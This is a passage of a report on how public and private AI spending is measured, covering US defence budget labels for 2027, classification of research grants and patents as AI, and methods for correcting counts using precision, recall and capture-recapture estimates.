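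A search for "AI" as a separate word would skip "AI2", but a search for the capital letters anywhere in a title, the kind that finds JAIC, would include it. If the AI2 money were added to the $4.2 billion, it would make up 12% of the total. It is larger than the request for the pace-setting projects. In fiscal 2025, a false match of this size would have equalled nearly a third of the official AI total.

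### What Congress has done with the 2027 request

Congress had enacted none of the $102.5 billion by 3 December 2026. All of it was in the mandatory part of the request, $350 billion that the administration asked for outside the annual spending bills. Republicans planned to provide the money through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority.

*Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"* (Mesa, 2026) reports that House Republicans proposed a reconciliation plan in July with $60 billion for defence. That is less than the request for drones and AI alone. The House adopted the budget resolution by two votes, but the Senate did not vote on one before the midterm elections in November. CBS News' *Thune says it's still an "open question" whether Senate GOP can pass* reports that John Thune, the Senate majority leader, was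 unsure that month whether he had the votes. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, so Republicans will no longer be able to use reconciliation.

*House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) describes a 216 to 212 vote in July on the annual defence policy bill. That bill authorises programmes, but an appropriations act or a reconciliation law has to provide the money, although the headline could suggest that the House had already granted it. MeriTalk reported that the House Armed Services Committee's version left out the $350 billion.

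Senate appropriators moved nearly $69 billion of the mandatory request into their regular spending bill, according to *Defense, 2027*, a summary by the Senate Appropriations Committee's Republican members. New multiyear munitions contracts ($40.6 billion), the Golden Dome missile shield ($9.4 billion) and F-35 fighters ($5.7 billion) appear to account for about $56 billion of it, which would leave no more than about $13 billion for everything else, including drones and AI infrastructure. The summary lists an extra $3 billion for the group that runs the drone programme and $2 billion for counter-drone work.

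*Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reported on 3 December that government funding would run out on 11 December. Senate leaders were preparing to combine a stopgap spending measure with the defence policy bill, and the parties had not agreed on a full-year defence budget. A stopgap would not help the AI infrastructure programme, which has no earlier funding to extend.

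Even if Congress granted the money, agencies could take years to commit it. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* reports that agencies had obligated only half of the defence money from the 2025 reconciliation law almost a year after it passed. That law also makes labelled spending harder to trace because, according to the Congressional Research Service, Congress granted the money for broad purposes without the usual statement linking each provision to a budget line.

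### Project inventories and research totals

Another way to label AI is to list individual projects. GAO reported in 2022 that the Pentagon's first AI inventory contained 685 projects as of April 2021. The inventory left out classified projects and those paid for from the operations and maintenance account, which covers day-to-day running costs.

Those exclusions would matter more today. An inventory built on the 2021 rules would miss the $12.3 billion operations line, which is 27% of the AI infrastructure request, and any classified part of the AI-enabled deterrence work. A count of projects also doesn't include dollar amounts, so a small software trial and a multibillion-dollar data centre programme each count as one project.

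Civilian agencies label their own research for the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development (NITRD) programme, which coordinates federal computing research and publishes the totals in an annual supplement to the president's budget. NITRD's AI total across agencies, called the AI crosscut, separates research mainly about AI from AI work in other fields, such as robotics. Readers can include or exclude the second group, which partly solves the problem of mixed programmes.

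Stanford HAI's 2023 AI Index used the NITRD figures to put civilian AI research spending at $1.7 billion in fiscal 2022, about three times the 2018 amount. Some of that growth could come from agencies relabelling existing computing research as AI. The NITRD figures also leave out military research and purchases of AI products, so they measure something quite different from the Pentagon's totals. Adding the two would still miss what civilian agencies spend on using AI.

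The EU has set AI spending targets without a matching way to track the money. In 2018 the European Commission aimed for €20 billion of public and private AI investment across the EU by the end of 2020, and then €20 billion a year over the following decade. The European Court of Auditors reported in 2024 that the Commission had increased AI research spending from the EU budget. But it found the overall investment targets vague and unchanged since 2018, and criticised the monitoring of what the investments achieved.

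The targets are hard to check because they combine EU grants, national budgets and company spending, each of which needs its own labels. A government that applies the AI label broadly would appear to contribute more than a government that counts only dedicated AI programmes.

### Reasons to over-label and under-label

Officials are likely to label more spending as AI when their leaders want to see AI spending. A programme manager who describes a logistics system as AI-enabled may have a better chance of keeping its funding, and a department can use the label to show that it is following a president's priorities. An international target gives governments a similar reason to count more spending as AI. Officials can over-label without saying anything false, for example by stating truthfully that a $100 million programme "uses AI" and then counting all $100 million.

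Officials also have reasons to leave the label off. In the United States, a purchase labelled as AI can be subject to extra buying rules and listed in a public inventory. A military service may not want rivals to know which of its weapons use AI, or may want to avoid the political opposition that autonomous weapons attract. The AI-enabled deterrence item is unusual because the department published the label and the amount but kept the details secret. Outsiders can include the $2.4 billion in a total, but they cannot check whether the money is for AI.

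Some spending is mislabelled simply because it is often easier to put money into an existing budget line than to create a new one. This may be why the largest AI purchase in the 2027 request is listed under "Major Equipment".

These pressures may not cancel out, and they can change within a few years. If a new administration makes AI a priority, labelled spending may rise before any agency changes what it buys. A long series of labelled totals is therefore weaker evidence of growth than a set of budget lines whose contents an analyst has checked each year.

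### Evidence from climate aid

Climate aid shows how inaccurate self-assigned labels can be. Donor countries use the Rio markers to report whether climate change is a principal objective of each aid project, a significant objective or not an objective. They score their own projects, and they benefit from a high total because they have promised climate money to poorer countries.

In *Coding Error or Statistical Embellishment?* (2011), Axel Michaelowa and Katharina Michaelowa compared their own classification of aid projects with donors' labels for projects meant to reduce emissions. They found that many projects that donors had labelled as climate aid did not fit the description. The errors were related to politics in the donor countries, which suggests that carelessness was not the only cause.

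AI labels have some of the same weaknesses. The definition is loose, the agency that benefits from the label assigns it, and a programme with a small AI component can count in full. The climate study therefore gives good reason to expect large errors in AI labels where officials gain from a high total.

Climate aid is a much weaker guide to the size of errors in AI budget labels. Climate donors mostly had reasons to over-label, while defence officials sometimes want to hide AI work. Climate markers also apply to individual projects in a public database, so researchers could recode them independently. With a defence heading, a researcher may not know which lines make up the total, and the justification for the most relevant one may be classified. An estimator shouldn't use an error rate from climate aid to correct an AI total, but can repeat the recoding on the lines that are public, starting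 with the largest.

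## Classifying research grants and patents as AI

Research grants are easier for outsiders to check than budget headings because most public funders publish a short summary of each project, which researchers can use to decide which projects are AI without relying on the agency's label. Patents contain far more text, and they cover companies that publish little else about their research. Several teams have classified grants and patents in bulk, but their totals for the same country and years can differ nearly fourfold for grants and ninefold for patents.

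### How Fundstat counts AI grants

Fundstat is an OECD project that applies one method to many countries' grant records. Its pilot study, *Measuring the AI content of government-funded R&D projects* (Yamashita, Murakami and colleagues, 2021), searched 13 funding databases from eight countries and the EU. The American databases belong to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most other fields. The rest come from Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Spain and the European Commission.

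The team counted a project as AI-related if it helped create AI tools or used existing AI tools to make a new contribution to another field. Under this broad definition, a grant to find tumours with machine learning would qualify.

The team started its list of search terms by merging the AI terms that NIH uses to index medical literature with a list from an influential paper on the subject. It then expanded the list using word2vec, a program that assigns similar strings of numbers to words used in similar contexts. The team ran word2vec on text from AI journals and picked out words whose numbers were close to those of terms already on the list. After removing the most ambiguous candidates, it repeated the process on text from the funding databases. This second pass could add words that grant applicants use but journal authors don't.

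Finally, the team divided the list into core and non-core terms. Core terms, such as "machine learning" and "computer vision", clearly refer to AI. Non-core terms also have another meaning. A "neural network", for example, can be software or part of a brain. A project counts as AI-related if its abstract contains at least one core term or at least two non-core terms. An abstract about how neural networks in mice store memories would therefore be excluded, unless it used another non-core term.

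When a funding database is not public, the OECD can send the code to the agency, which runs it on its own records and returns only the results. This allows the data to include grants that outsiders cannot see, so outsiders cannot check which projects matched.

The count rises from $207 million in 2001 to almost $3.6 billion in 2019, or about 17% a year. Part of that increase comes from databases that do not cover the whole period. Without the four databases with the shortest records, the total grows from $525 million in 2008 to $2.2 billion in 2018, or about 15% a year. Uneven coverage therefore probably explains little of the growth.

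Inflation explains more of the increase. According to *EU, NIH, NSF are the world’s largest public funders of artificial intelligence* (2021), a news item from the research-policy outlet Science|Business, the figures are in current prices. Adjusting them for US consumer price inflation would reduce the seventeenfold increase to roughly twelvefold. The last year, 2019, is also unusual because EU funding for AI projects doubled, making the EU's programmes the largest single source.

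The team's two-term rule and its removal of ambiguous words reduce false positives. *A new approach to measuring government investment in AI-related R&D*, the team's summary of the study, gives no figures for precision or recall, so it is hard to judge how many false positives remain. The keyword list predates ChatGPT, so anyone extending the series would probably need to add terms such as "large language model" and rerun the search for every year.

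The 13 databases also cover only part of public research. None belongs to a defence ministry, so they leave out DARPA, the Pentagon research agency that has funded AI since the 1960s. Germany, South Korea and China are missing. Because Fundstat counts projects, it misses the general funding that governments give universities, some of which pays the salaries of AI researchers. NIH and NSF account for more than three-quarters of the money found between 2001 and 2019, so the growth rate mostly describes two American agencies.

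### Grants that develop AI and grants that use it

Stanford HAI counts 22,364 AI grants from US agencies between 2013 and 2024, worth $15.9 billion. Judging by its chart, the annual total rose from about $0.4 billion in 2019 to $5.1 billion in 2024. NSF was the largest funder before grants from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, began to rise steeply in 2020. By 2024 HHS had narrowly overtaken NSF, whose share was 38%.

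Fundstat shows far more US federal funding for AI than Stanford HAI's AI Index does. ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2021), from a Washington think tank, uses the OECD study to put AI funding from NIH and NSF at $1.6 billion in 2019. The AI Index chart implies $0.43 billion for all US agencies that year, and $1.1 billion for 2013 to 2019 combined.

Fundstat searched research abstracts, which usually describe a project's methods. Stanford HAI's AI Index searched federal award records, where descriptions can be much shorter, and applied the same cut-off as for contracts, ignoring money obligated before AI first appeared. Both choices would lower the AI Index total, but finding out which matters more would require matching the two sets of grants one by one.

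A newer count of NIH grants also gives a total well above the AI Index's. *An Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in NIH-Funded Research* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, to classify 58,746 projects from fiscal 2025 by their titles, abstracts and index terms. The prompt limited the AI label to projects where AI had a substantive role, whether the researchers were developing AI or applying it. The model labeled 9,363 projects, or 15.9%, as AI. These projects received an average of $675,129 each, or about $6.3 billion in total, while Stanford HAI's figures imply about $2.1 billion for the whole health department in 2024.

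Most of the NIH projects apply AI to medicine. Typical model-generated descriptions of how they use AI are "predictive modeling for treatment outcomes" and "AI for automating radiotherapy treatment planning". Other descriptions look doubtful, such as the one for 11 projects, "single-cell RNA sequencing for gene expression analysis", which is a laboratory technique that does not require AI. Nananukul and Kejriwal reviewed and refined the coding rules as they worked, but they report no error rate.

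The difference between developing AI and using it can matter more than the error rate. A grant for a new way to train language models improves AI, while one that uses existing software to predict which kidney transplants will fail applies it to medicine. Forecasters should exclude the kidney grant when measuring how fast AI is improving but include it when measuring how widely AI has spread.

Anyone who classifies the kidney grant as AI also has to decide how much of its money to count. Suppose the grant is worth $700,000, close to the average in both American datasets, and $70,000 of that pays for a data scientist while the rest pays for nurses, tissue samples and laboratory work. Counting the whole grant would overstate AI spending tenfold. If AI work took up a quarter of the money in the average NIH project (an illustrative share), the $6.3 billion would fall to about $1.6 billion. The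 overstatement is much smaller for grants that develop AI, because most of their money pays for AI work.

Stanford HAI's yearly grant total rose nearly twelvefold between 2019 and 2024, and health grants made up a growing share of it. Health grants probably fund less AI work per dollar than NSF grants. If so, spending on AI work grew more slowly than the total.

Fundstat's analysts tried to separate the two kinds of research with topic modelling, which groups documents by the words that often occur together. They sorted the AI projects into 21 topics under five themes. In six of the 13 databases, the most common projects were about AI techniques or fields such as computer vision, while in the other seven, applications were more common. An estimator could use such groups to publish one total for research on AI and another for research that uses it, much as the NITRD programme does for civilian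 agencies.

Applicants write the abstracts and have reasons to mention AI. NIH's AI projects received 13.4% more money on average than its other projects, although this may only mean that larger projects are more likely to include some AI. Nananukul and Kejriwal also cite research linking promotional language in applications to their success. Fashionable wording could therefore inflate grant counts as well as contract counts.

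Published breakdowns can contain simpler mistakes. Stanford HAI reports that California, Massachusetts and New York received less than 16% of AI grant money, but its own figures for the three states add up to about $4.8 billion, or 30% of the total.

### Four ways to find an AI patent

A patent gives an inventor exclusive rights to an invention for a limited time in return for publishing how it works. According to *AI Patents in the United States and China* (Fang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), neither country's patent office has an official AI category, so researchers have to create their own. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence as a General Purpose Technology with Patent Data* (Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues, 2022) compared four methods of identifying AI patents among those the US office granted between 1990 and 2019.

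The keyword method searches each patent's title, abstract, claims and description for more than 40 terms related to symbolic systems, learning algorithms and robotics. Hötte and colleagues found that four of these terms ("machine learning", "neural network", "robot" and "pattern recognition") identify most of the patents the method finds. The method is easy to repeat, but it could count a patent for a welding robot that follows a fixed path as AI and miss a learning algorithm that the applicant described in unusual words.

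The science-citation method marks a patent as AI, whatever its wording, if it cites at least one paper that Web of Science, a large index of research journals, classifies as AI. Hötte and colleagues took the links from a database that matches patent citations to papers, keeping only matches with an estimated precision of 99.5% and recall of 93%. Those rates measure only whether the software matched the right paper, so a patent for a medical scanner that cites an AI paper in passing could still count as AI. Only about a third of the US patents granted in 2019 cite any science, so the method cannot find AI in the rest.

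In 2019, the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN agency for patents and trademarks, published a method for identifying AI patents by their wording and their classification codes, which patent offices use to file patents by technical field. Some codes and phrases are specific enough to identify an AI patent on their own, while in other cases a patent needs both a code and a phrase. WIPO's lists cover AI techniques such as deep learning, functions such as vision and language, and uses in fields such as health and defence.

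Researchers at the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) trained a machine learning classifier to identify AI patents. They divided AI into eight fields: machine learning, evolutionary computation, natural language processing, speech, vision, knowledge processing, planning and control, and hardware. For each field, they assembled a "seed" set of patents that several classification systems all placed in that field. They then drew an "anti-seed" set of non-AI examples at random from patents unrelated to the seed set by family, code or citation. The classifier learned to distinguish the two sets using the patents' abstracts, claims and citations.

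The office published the results as the Artificial Intelligence Patent Dataset, whose first version covers 13.2 million patents and published applications from 1976 to 2020. The researchers drew the non-AI examples from patents unrelated to the seed set, so the classifier's training data included few inventions that resemble AI but aren't, such as conventional control software.

### Four different counts

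| Method | AI patents, 1990 to 2019 | Average yearly growth | Trend in the last few years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 67,187 | 16% | Speeding up |
| Science citations | 178,004 | 15% | Slowing |
| WIPO codes and words | 158,652 | 14% | Speeding up |
| USPTO classifier | 595,047 | 13% | Levelling off |

Each method classified 1% to 2% of US patents as AI in the 1990s, but by 2019 the shares ranged from 3% to 17%. The OECD's *Advancing the Measurement of Investments in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses patent data to estimate how much of a country's research spending is AI, so the choice of method can change spending estimates.

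Together the four methods classify 735,565 patents as AI, but only 10,859 appear in all four sets. Hötte and colleagues report this overlap as 1.36% of the combined set, though their counts give 1.48%. The keyword set is so small that the overlap could not have exceeded 9%, but even within that set, only about one in six patents appears in all three of the others. The USPTO set is by far the largest, yet it omits 140,518 patents that the other methods identify. The methods therefore differ in which inventions they classify as AI as well as in how broadly they define it.

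For any two methods, about 20% or less of the patents that at least one classifies as AI are classified as AI by both. WIPO's method overlaps most with the others, and the keyword method overlaps least.

Hötte and colleagues asked whether AI behaves like a general purpose technology, one that improves quickly, spreads across the economy and leads to further inventions, as electricity did. They tested each set of patents for growth, generality and complementarity.

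Generality measures how widely other fields build on a group of patents. Its formula is 1 − Σs², where s is the share of citations that come from each outside field. If four fields each supplied a quarter of the citations, the score would be 1 − 4 × 0.25², or 0.75. The keyword patents scored 0.76, the science-citation patents 0.73, the WIPO patents 0.72 and the USPTO patents 0.68.

Complementarity measures how many technical fields an invention belongs to. At a detailed level of classification, patents identified as AI by the WIPO method had an average of 2.05 field codes, compared with 1.97 for those identified by science citations, 1.88 for keywords and 1.64 for the USPTO method.

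Patents selected by the keyword method ranked first on growth and generality, and those selected by the USPTO classifier ranked last on nearly every measure. These rankings do not show that the keyword method is the most accurate, because a list of fashionable terms will tend to select fast-growing inventions. Hötte and colleagues explicitly did not judge which method identifies AI best. They also warn that someone who wants to present AI as a general purpose technology could get that result by choosing keywords.

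The choice of method could also change a government's conclusions about policy. Britain launched a national AI strategy in 2021, expecting rapid growth in AI. The keyword and WIPO counts support that expectation, but the USPTO count indicates that growth in AI patenting had plateaued since 2010. All four methods show the same general pattern of slower growth from the 1990s to the early 2000s and faster growth after 2010. Hötte and colleagues recommend using several methods together.

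### Newer classifiers

The patent office has since rebuilt its classifier and extended the dataset to patents and applications published through 2023, about 15.4 million in all (Pairolero, Finlayson and Toole 2025). The new classifier replaces word2vec representations with BERT for Patents, a language model that takes account of the words around each term. It was also trained on more borderline examples, which the original training set lacked.

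Pairolero and colleagues tested the two versions on documents where they disagreed. The new version had 68.18% precision and 78.95% recall, against 50% and 21.05% for the old one. Because the test used only disputed documents, these figures understate how well either version does on ordinary patents. The figures exactly match a sample of 30 documents, 19 of them AI, with the new version correct on 15 of the 22 it marked as AI and the old version correct on 4 of 8. If the sample was that small, the new version is very probably better, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

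Fang and colleagues report much better results from PatentSBERTa, a language model pretrained on patent text, which they trained further on the office's seed and anti-seed sets. On the fifth of the examples they held out for testing, it reached 97.0% precision and 91.3% recall. They report 40.5% precision and 37.5% recall for the office's original classifier. That classifier's overall accuracy was about 87%, but a classifier that labeled every patent non-AI would score above 80% if more than 80% of the test patents were non-AI.

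At 40.5% precision and 37.5% recall, the original count of 595,047 would be only about 7% too low, because the patents wrongly included would nearly offset the AI patents missed. But most of the patents counted would not be AI patents, so a ranking of companies or fields based on them could be badly off.

The 97% figure probably overstates how well the newer classifier does on all patents. The test examples came from the same seed and anti-seed sets as the training examples, and likely included few borderline patents. Fang and colleagues' strongest other evidence is that patents only their classifier marks as AI have closer citation links to the patents both classifiers mark than patents only the USPTO's classifier marks do. They compared their classifier's scores with those of the USPTO's original classifier, not the rebuilt one, so the two newer tools still lack a direct comparison.

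Another classifier, from *A Global Dataset Mapping the AI Innovation* (2025), was 97.7% accurate on the validation set but 90.8% accurate on an independent one. It still found 99.2% of the AI patents in the independent set, so nearly all of its mistakes there were non-AI patents labeled as AI. A count based on it would probably be too high.

General-purpose language models can also label patents without special training, and some researchers combine several models' labels by vote. *Large Language Model Consensus and Corpus-Adaptive Topic Modeling* (2026) warns that models can make the same mistakes and that a vote cannot replace labels from human experts. If three models all label any patent that mentions "optimisation" as AI, their vote will be unanimous but wrong whenever the term refers to ordinary engineering.

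The OECD's *Identifying emerging AI technologies using patent data* (2025) uses a simpler method that is easier to update. It combines classification codes with a list of AI phrases and accounts for generative AI, which barely existed when Hötte and colleagues' data ended. Readers can see why the method accepted a patent, which is hard with a neural network. However, *Data and methods for identifying artificial intelligence-related patents* found substantial limits in the widely used methods, and its newly trained models did much better. An estimator who needs to explain each decision may still prefer the OECD's rules and check a sample by hand.

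### Why patents follow spending poorly

Even a perfect classifier would give a poor measure of AI spending, because much of the money now goes on chips, electricity and data centres, which produce few patents for the company that buys them. IBM, Microsoft, Google and Amazon are among the leading holders of US AI patents in Fang and colleagues' data, but IBM spends a small fraction of what the other three spend on data centres.

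Patents also appear late. Offices usually publish an application 18 months after filing, and granting the patent often takes another year or more. American applicants who do not file abroad can ask the office to keep an application secret until it grants the patent. Hötte and colleagues and Fang and colleagues both count patents by grant year. The 2023 figures therefore mostly reflect research from 2021 or earlier and contain very little of the work that followed ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

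Fang and colleagues found that US patent grants, including those for AI, have declined since 2020, while federal AI grant money in Stanford HAI's data rose from about $0.7 billion in 2020 to $4.0 billion in 2023. An analyst who used patents to track spending would have concluded that American AI research was shrinking. Counting patent applications by filing date reduces the delay, but data for the most recent 18 months are always incomplete, so a chart that includes them will show a decline that may not be real.

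Leading AI companies also have reasons not to patent their most valuable methods. A patent requires the inventor to explain the invention publicly. It would also be hard to catch a rival copying a patented technique for choosing data or training models, because rivals do this work inside their own data centres. Secrecy often protects such methods better. OpenAI, for example, declined to publish GPT-4's size or training method, citing competition and safety. As more AI spending goes to companies that keep their methods secret, patents will represent a smaller share of it.

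National rules also affect the count. The European Patent Convention excludes computer programs and mathematical methods "as such", and US courts have rejected many software patents as abstract ideas since a 2014 Supreme Court ruling. The same research could therefore produce a patent in one country and none in another. Patent names are also easy to confuse. A US "utility patent" corresponds to a Chinese "invention patent", while a Chinese "utility model" is a lesser right that gets much less scrutiny. Fang and colleagues correctly compare utility patents with invention patents, but a total that included utility models would exaggerate China's lead.

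Figures for "US patents" usually count patents that the US patent office granted, including many to foreign companies. A Korean company that does its research in Seoul and patents the result in the United States adds to the US count, though it may have spent nothing there.

Subsidies can increase the number of patents without any increase in research. For years, Chinese local governments paid applicants for filing patents or having them granted, until the national patent office ordered them to phase out the payments between 2021 and 2025. A company paid for each patent has a reason to split one invention into several applications.

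Fang and colleagues count 183,302 AI patents granted in China in 2023 and 48,197 in the United States. China also granted about four times as many patents overall, so AI's share was nearly the same, at 20.5% in China and 21.2% in the United States. If subsidies inflated patent counts in all fields by the same proportion, the shares would be easier to compare than the counts. The shares would still be misleading if local officials paid more for AI patents than for others.

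Fang and colleagues argue against dismissing Chinese patents from universities and state-owned companies as filings made to please officials. Private Chinese firms cite these patents more often than they cite other private firms' patents. The citations are evidence that the inventions are useful, but they don't measure how much anyone spent on them.

### What patents are good for

Patents cover a long period in a fairly consistent form. US records include full abstracts and claims from 1976 onward, while most AI spending data begin in the 2010s. Examiners review the claims, so applicants have less freedom to add fashionable terms to them than to a press release or grant application. An analyst can also apply one classifier to every year, which avoids some of the breaks caused by changing budget labels.

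Patent records identify the applicant, inventors, location and technical field, so they are useful for finding out what kind of AI research companies and universities do, and where. Fang and colleagues found that natural language processing patents grew steadily in the United States to 7,930 in 2020 and then declined moderately, while in China they were few until 2020 and then rose sharply. No published budget provides that much detail about private research. Adding the fields together would count many patents more than once, because 46% of US AI patents and 49% of Chinese ones belong to at least two fields.

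Classifications of grants and patents as AI are most reliable for showing large changes within one country. Fang and colleagues found that AI's share of Chinese patents rose from 3% in 2014 to 20.5% in 2023. Classification errors that stayed constant from year to year would be unlikely to produce such a large rise on their own. The exact size of the rise is less certain, because Fang and colleagues trained their classifier on American patents and had no hand-labelled Chinese patents to test it on. They checked it indirectly, by showing that the Chinese patents it marks as AI cite American AI patents more often and use similar vocabulary. The citations are better evidence, since a classifier that works from text will select patents with similar wording.

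## Measuring the error in an AI count

A patent classifier's published accuracy depends on which patents its makers tested it on, and counts of AI contracts seldom come with an accuracy figure. But anyone who can get the records can measure the error by reading a sample of those a search marked as AI and a sample of those it left out. They can then use the results to turn the raw count into an estimate with a margin of error.

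### Agreeing on what is AI

Before reading any records, the analyst should write down the definition and how it applies to awkward cases, such as whether a contract counts if the vendor adds a chatbot to maintenance software, and for how much of its price. Two people then read each sampled record separately, without knowing whether the search marked it. Afterwards they settle their disagreements, and if the same dispute keeps coming up, they change the definition and reread the records it affects.

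People checking a passage tend to agree with the search's answer if they already know it. In *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), a study of AI disclosures in companies' annual reports, one person labelled 474 passages, and the researchers then rechecked every passage where that person and an automated classifier disagreed. This kind of recheck can raise the classifier's score but not lower it, because it skips passages that the person and the classifier both got wrong.

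People can agree fairly well on whether a patent involves AI. In *Automated Neural Patent Landscaping in the Small Data Regime* (2024), students with at least two years of AI research experience reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.806 on this question, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Contract descriptions such as "technical support services" give far less detail than patent abstracts, so two people reading them would probably agree less.

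When few records involve AI, the percentage on which readers agree is a poor measure of reliability. Suppose two people read the same 1,000 contracts and each mark 30 as AI, with no overlap. They still agree on 94% of the contracts, because both left 940 unmarked. Kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, is slightly below zero.

However, kappa can be low even when two readers agree on most records. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of scientists judged whether the criticisms in peer reviews were correct. On reviews written by people, they agreed 84.7% of the time, but kappa was only 0.12 because most criticisms received the same verdict, so chance alone would produce a lot of agreement. Another statistic, Gwet's AC1, was 0.81 for the same answers. An analyst can avoid having to choose between the statistics by publishing how many records both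 readers marked and how many only one did.

### The correction

Multiplying the counted total by precision gives the AI money that the search found. Dividing that by recall, the share of all AI money that the search found, gives the true total:

true total = counted total × precision ÷ recall

In an invented example, a search with a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.4 produces a count of $7.2 billion, the size of Denford and colleagues' total for US federal contracts. Of that count, $4.32 billion is real AI spending and $2.88 billion is other spending. Since the $4.32 billion is only 40% of all AI spending, the true total is $10.8 billion. The raw count is a third too low, even though it includes $2.88 billion that did not buy AI.

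When precision and recall are equal, the raw total is correct even if both are low. But most of what it counts may not be AI, as with the patent office's original classifier.

### Sampling by value

The correction works only if both rates are measured by dollar value. In another invented example, a search marks 100 contracts as AI. Of these, 98 are worth $1 million each, and 90 of the 98 are for AI. The other two are $100 million agreements for general IT support whose descriptions mention AI. Precision is 90% by number of contracts but about 30% by dollar value, because only $90 million of the $298 million bought AI.

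A random sample of 10 of the 100 contracts would probably miss the problem, because it would have an 81% chance of including neither of the large ones. The estimated precision would then be about 92%. A reviewer could read the two large contracts in about an hour and would then remove two-thirds of the counted money.

Real counts are often this lopsided. *UK public sector's £3.45 billion AI spend* (Horton, 2025) reports that the procurement-data company Tussell tagged 35 new British contracts, worth £88 million in total, as AI in June and July 2025. One of them, a £35 million National Highways contract with Deloitte for a "Chief Data Office", made up 40% of the money. If readers decided that only £5 million of it was for AI, the two-month total would fall by a third. A contract's size alone doesn't show that it was tagged by mistake, though. Tussell also lists a £176 million contract for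 Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol, which belongs in any AI total.

The analyst should therefore read every marked record above some value and sample only the rest. A convenient method, which auditors use, is to sample dollars instead of contracts. The analyst lines up the contracts end to end by value, picks 200 dollars at random and reads the contract that each one falls in. A contract's chance of being picked is proportional to its size, so the share of picked dollars that fall in AI contracts estimates precision by dollar value. A contract that is one-tenth AI counts as 0.1. With precision near 0.6, 200 picks give a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way.

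### Why recall is harder to measure

A researcher can measure precision by reading only the records that a search marked, but measuring recall requires finding AI among the unmarked records, where it is very rare. Only about 0.3% of the 6.1 million contracts in the World Bank dataset carry the AI label.

Suppose an analyst reads 1,000 unmarked contracts from that dataset and finds no AI in any of them. At the usual 95% confidence, the share of unmarked contracts that involve AI could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. That would mean about 18,000 missed AI contracts, as many as the dataset marks as AI, so the sample cannot rule out a recall of 50%.

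The margin of error on recall carries over to the corrected total. In the $7.2 billion example, suppose the sample found only 30 AI records, sampled in proportion to their dollar value, and the search had marked 12 of them. Recall would be 40%, plus or minus about 18 percentage points, and the corrected total could range from $7.5 billion to $19.2 billion, before allowing for any error in precision.

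An analyst can get a more precise estimate from the same reading time by concentrating on software, data services and research contracts, where missed AI is most likely, and weighting the results. If reviewers read one in 50 of those contracts and one in 5,000 of the others, each AI contract they find in the first group counts as 50 and each one in the second counts as 5,000. A single unexpected find among the catering contracts could therefore add thousands to the estimate. If that happens, the analyst should read more contracts from the second group rather than dismiss the find as a fluke.

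Testing a search against a list of known AI records takes much less work. *Quantifying the Benefit of Artificial Intelligence for Scientific Research* (2023) checked whether its list of AI terms found 100 papers that the preprint site arXiv files under AI headings. Those headings hold mainly work by AI specialists, so the test is weak evidence about recall on papers that apply AI to other subjects. Such papers made up most of the correct matches when the study checked precision on 100 papers that its terms had marked. It found 14 in core AI fields, 69 that applied AI to something else and 17 mistakes. Precision was therefore 83% if applications count as AI and 14% if they don't.

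### Estimating the total from two lists

Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by tagging one catch and counting the tagged fish in a second. An analyst with two separately made lists of AI contracts can estimate the total number of AI contracts the same way, from how many appear on both lists. One list might come from a keyword search and the other from known AI suppliers, as in CSET's *Tracking industry in government contracts*.

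Suppose the first list has 1,000 contracts, the second has 800, and 200 are on both. The second list caught 200 of the first list's 1,000, or 20%. If it also caught 20% of all AI contracts, there must be 800 ÷ 0.2, or 4,000. Chapman's formula makes a small adjustment that reduces the bias when the overlap is small:

total = (first list + 1) × (second list + 1) ÷ (overlap + 1) − 1

The estimated total is 1,001 × 801 ÷ 201 − 1, or about 3,988 contracts, with a 95% range of roughly 3,560 to 4,410 from chance. The two lists together hold 1,600 different contracts, so they would have missed about 60% of the total.

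The estimate is too low when both lists find the same obvious cases. Suppose 6,400 AI contracts exist, and half mention AI in their descriptions. The first list has 900 of these obvious contracts and 100 of the others, and the second has 700 and 100. If the lists are otherwise unrelated, they will share about 197 obvious contracts and 3 others. The overlap is again 200 and the formula again gives 3,988, which is 38% below the truth. The estimate also leaves out contracts that neither list could include, such as classified ones.

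The formula fails when the two lists use different definitions, because it treats every record on only one list as a miss by the other. If 500 of the second list's 800 contracts are for ordinary automation that the first list's definition excludes, only 300 are comparable. The same overlap of 200 then gives an estimate of 1,498 contracts in total instead of 3,988. Hötte and colleagues compared four ways of finding AI patents that differ in this way, so applying the formula to two of them would produce a number with no clear meaning. Before using the formula, the analyst has to check both lists against one definition and remove the records that don't meet it.

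Missed matches push the estimate up. If the two lists record 50 of the 200 shared contracts under different reference numbers and the analyst doesn't notice, the estimate rises to about 5,300. The method estimates the number of contracts, not their value. Multiplying the number missed by an average price is risky because a few missed contracts may be very large. The method therefore works best on small contracts, after someone has read all the large ones.

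### Language models as readers

A language model can read millions of records, but few tests have measured how well models recognise AI in procurement or grant text. For the World Bank's contracts, it is unclear which model was used. The catalogue and the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) name GPT-5, while *Reproducibility package for World Development Report 2026* (Nayyar, Siddharth and colleagues, 2026) names DeepSeek and Gemini and warns that exact reproduction of the labels is not guaranteed. Different models may have handled different stages. Labelling errors matter most for small groups: one chart uses only 36 contracts from low-income countries, so a single wrong label would change that group's percentages by almost three points.

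The closest test is on company reports. The automated classifier in *The AI Risk Observatory* found 97% of the passages about a company adopting AI, but only 57% of the passages it labelled as adoption were correctly labelled. By the correction formula, a raw count of adoption passages would be 70% too high. The classifier also found 97% of the passages about AI risks, and 82% of its risk labels were correct, so that count would be only 18% too high. Comparing the raw counts would therefore overstate how much companies write about adoption relative to risk. The classifier also labelled 40 passages as describing harm from AI, and all 40 labels were wrong. The researchers responded by reading every harm passage in the full collection, which is a sensible rule for any rare label.

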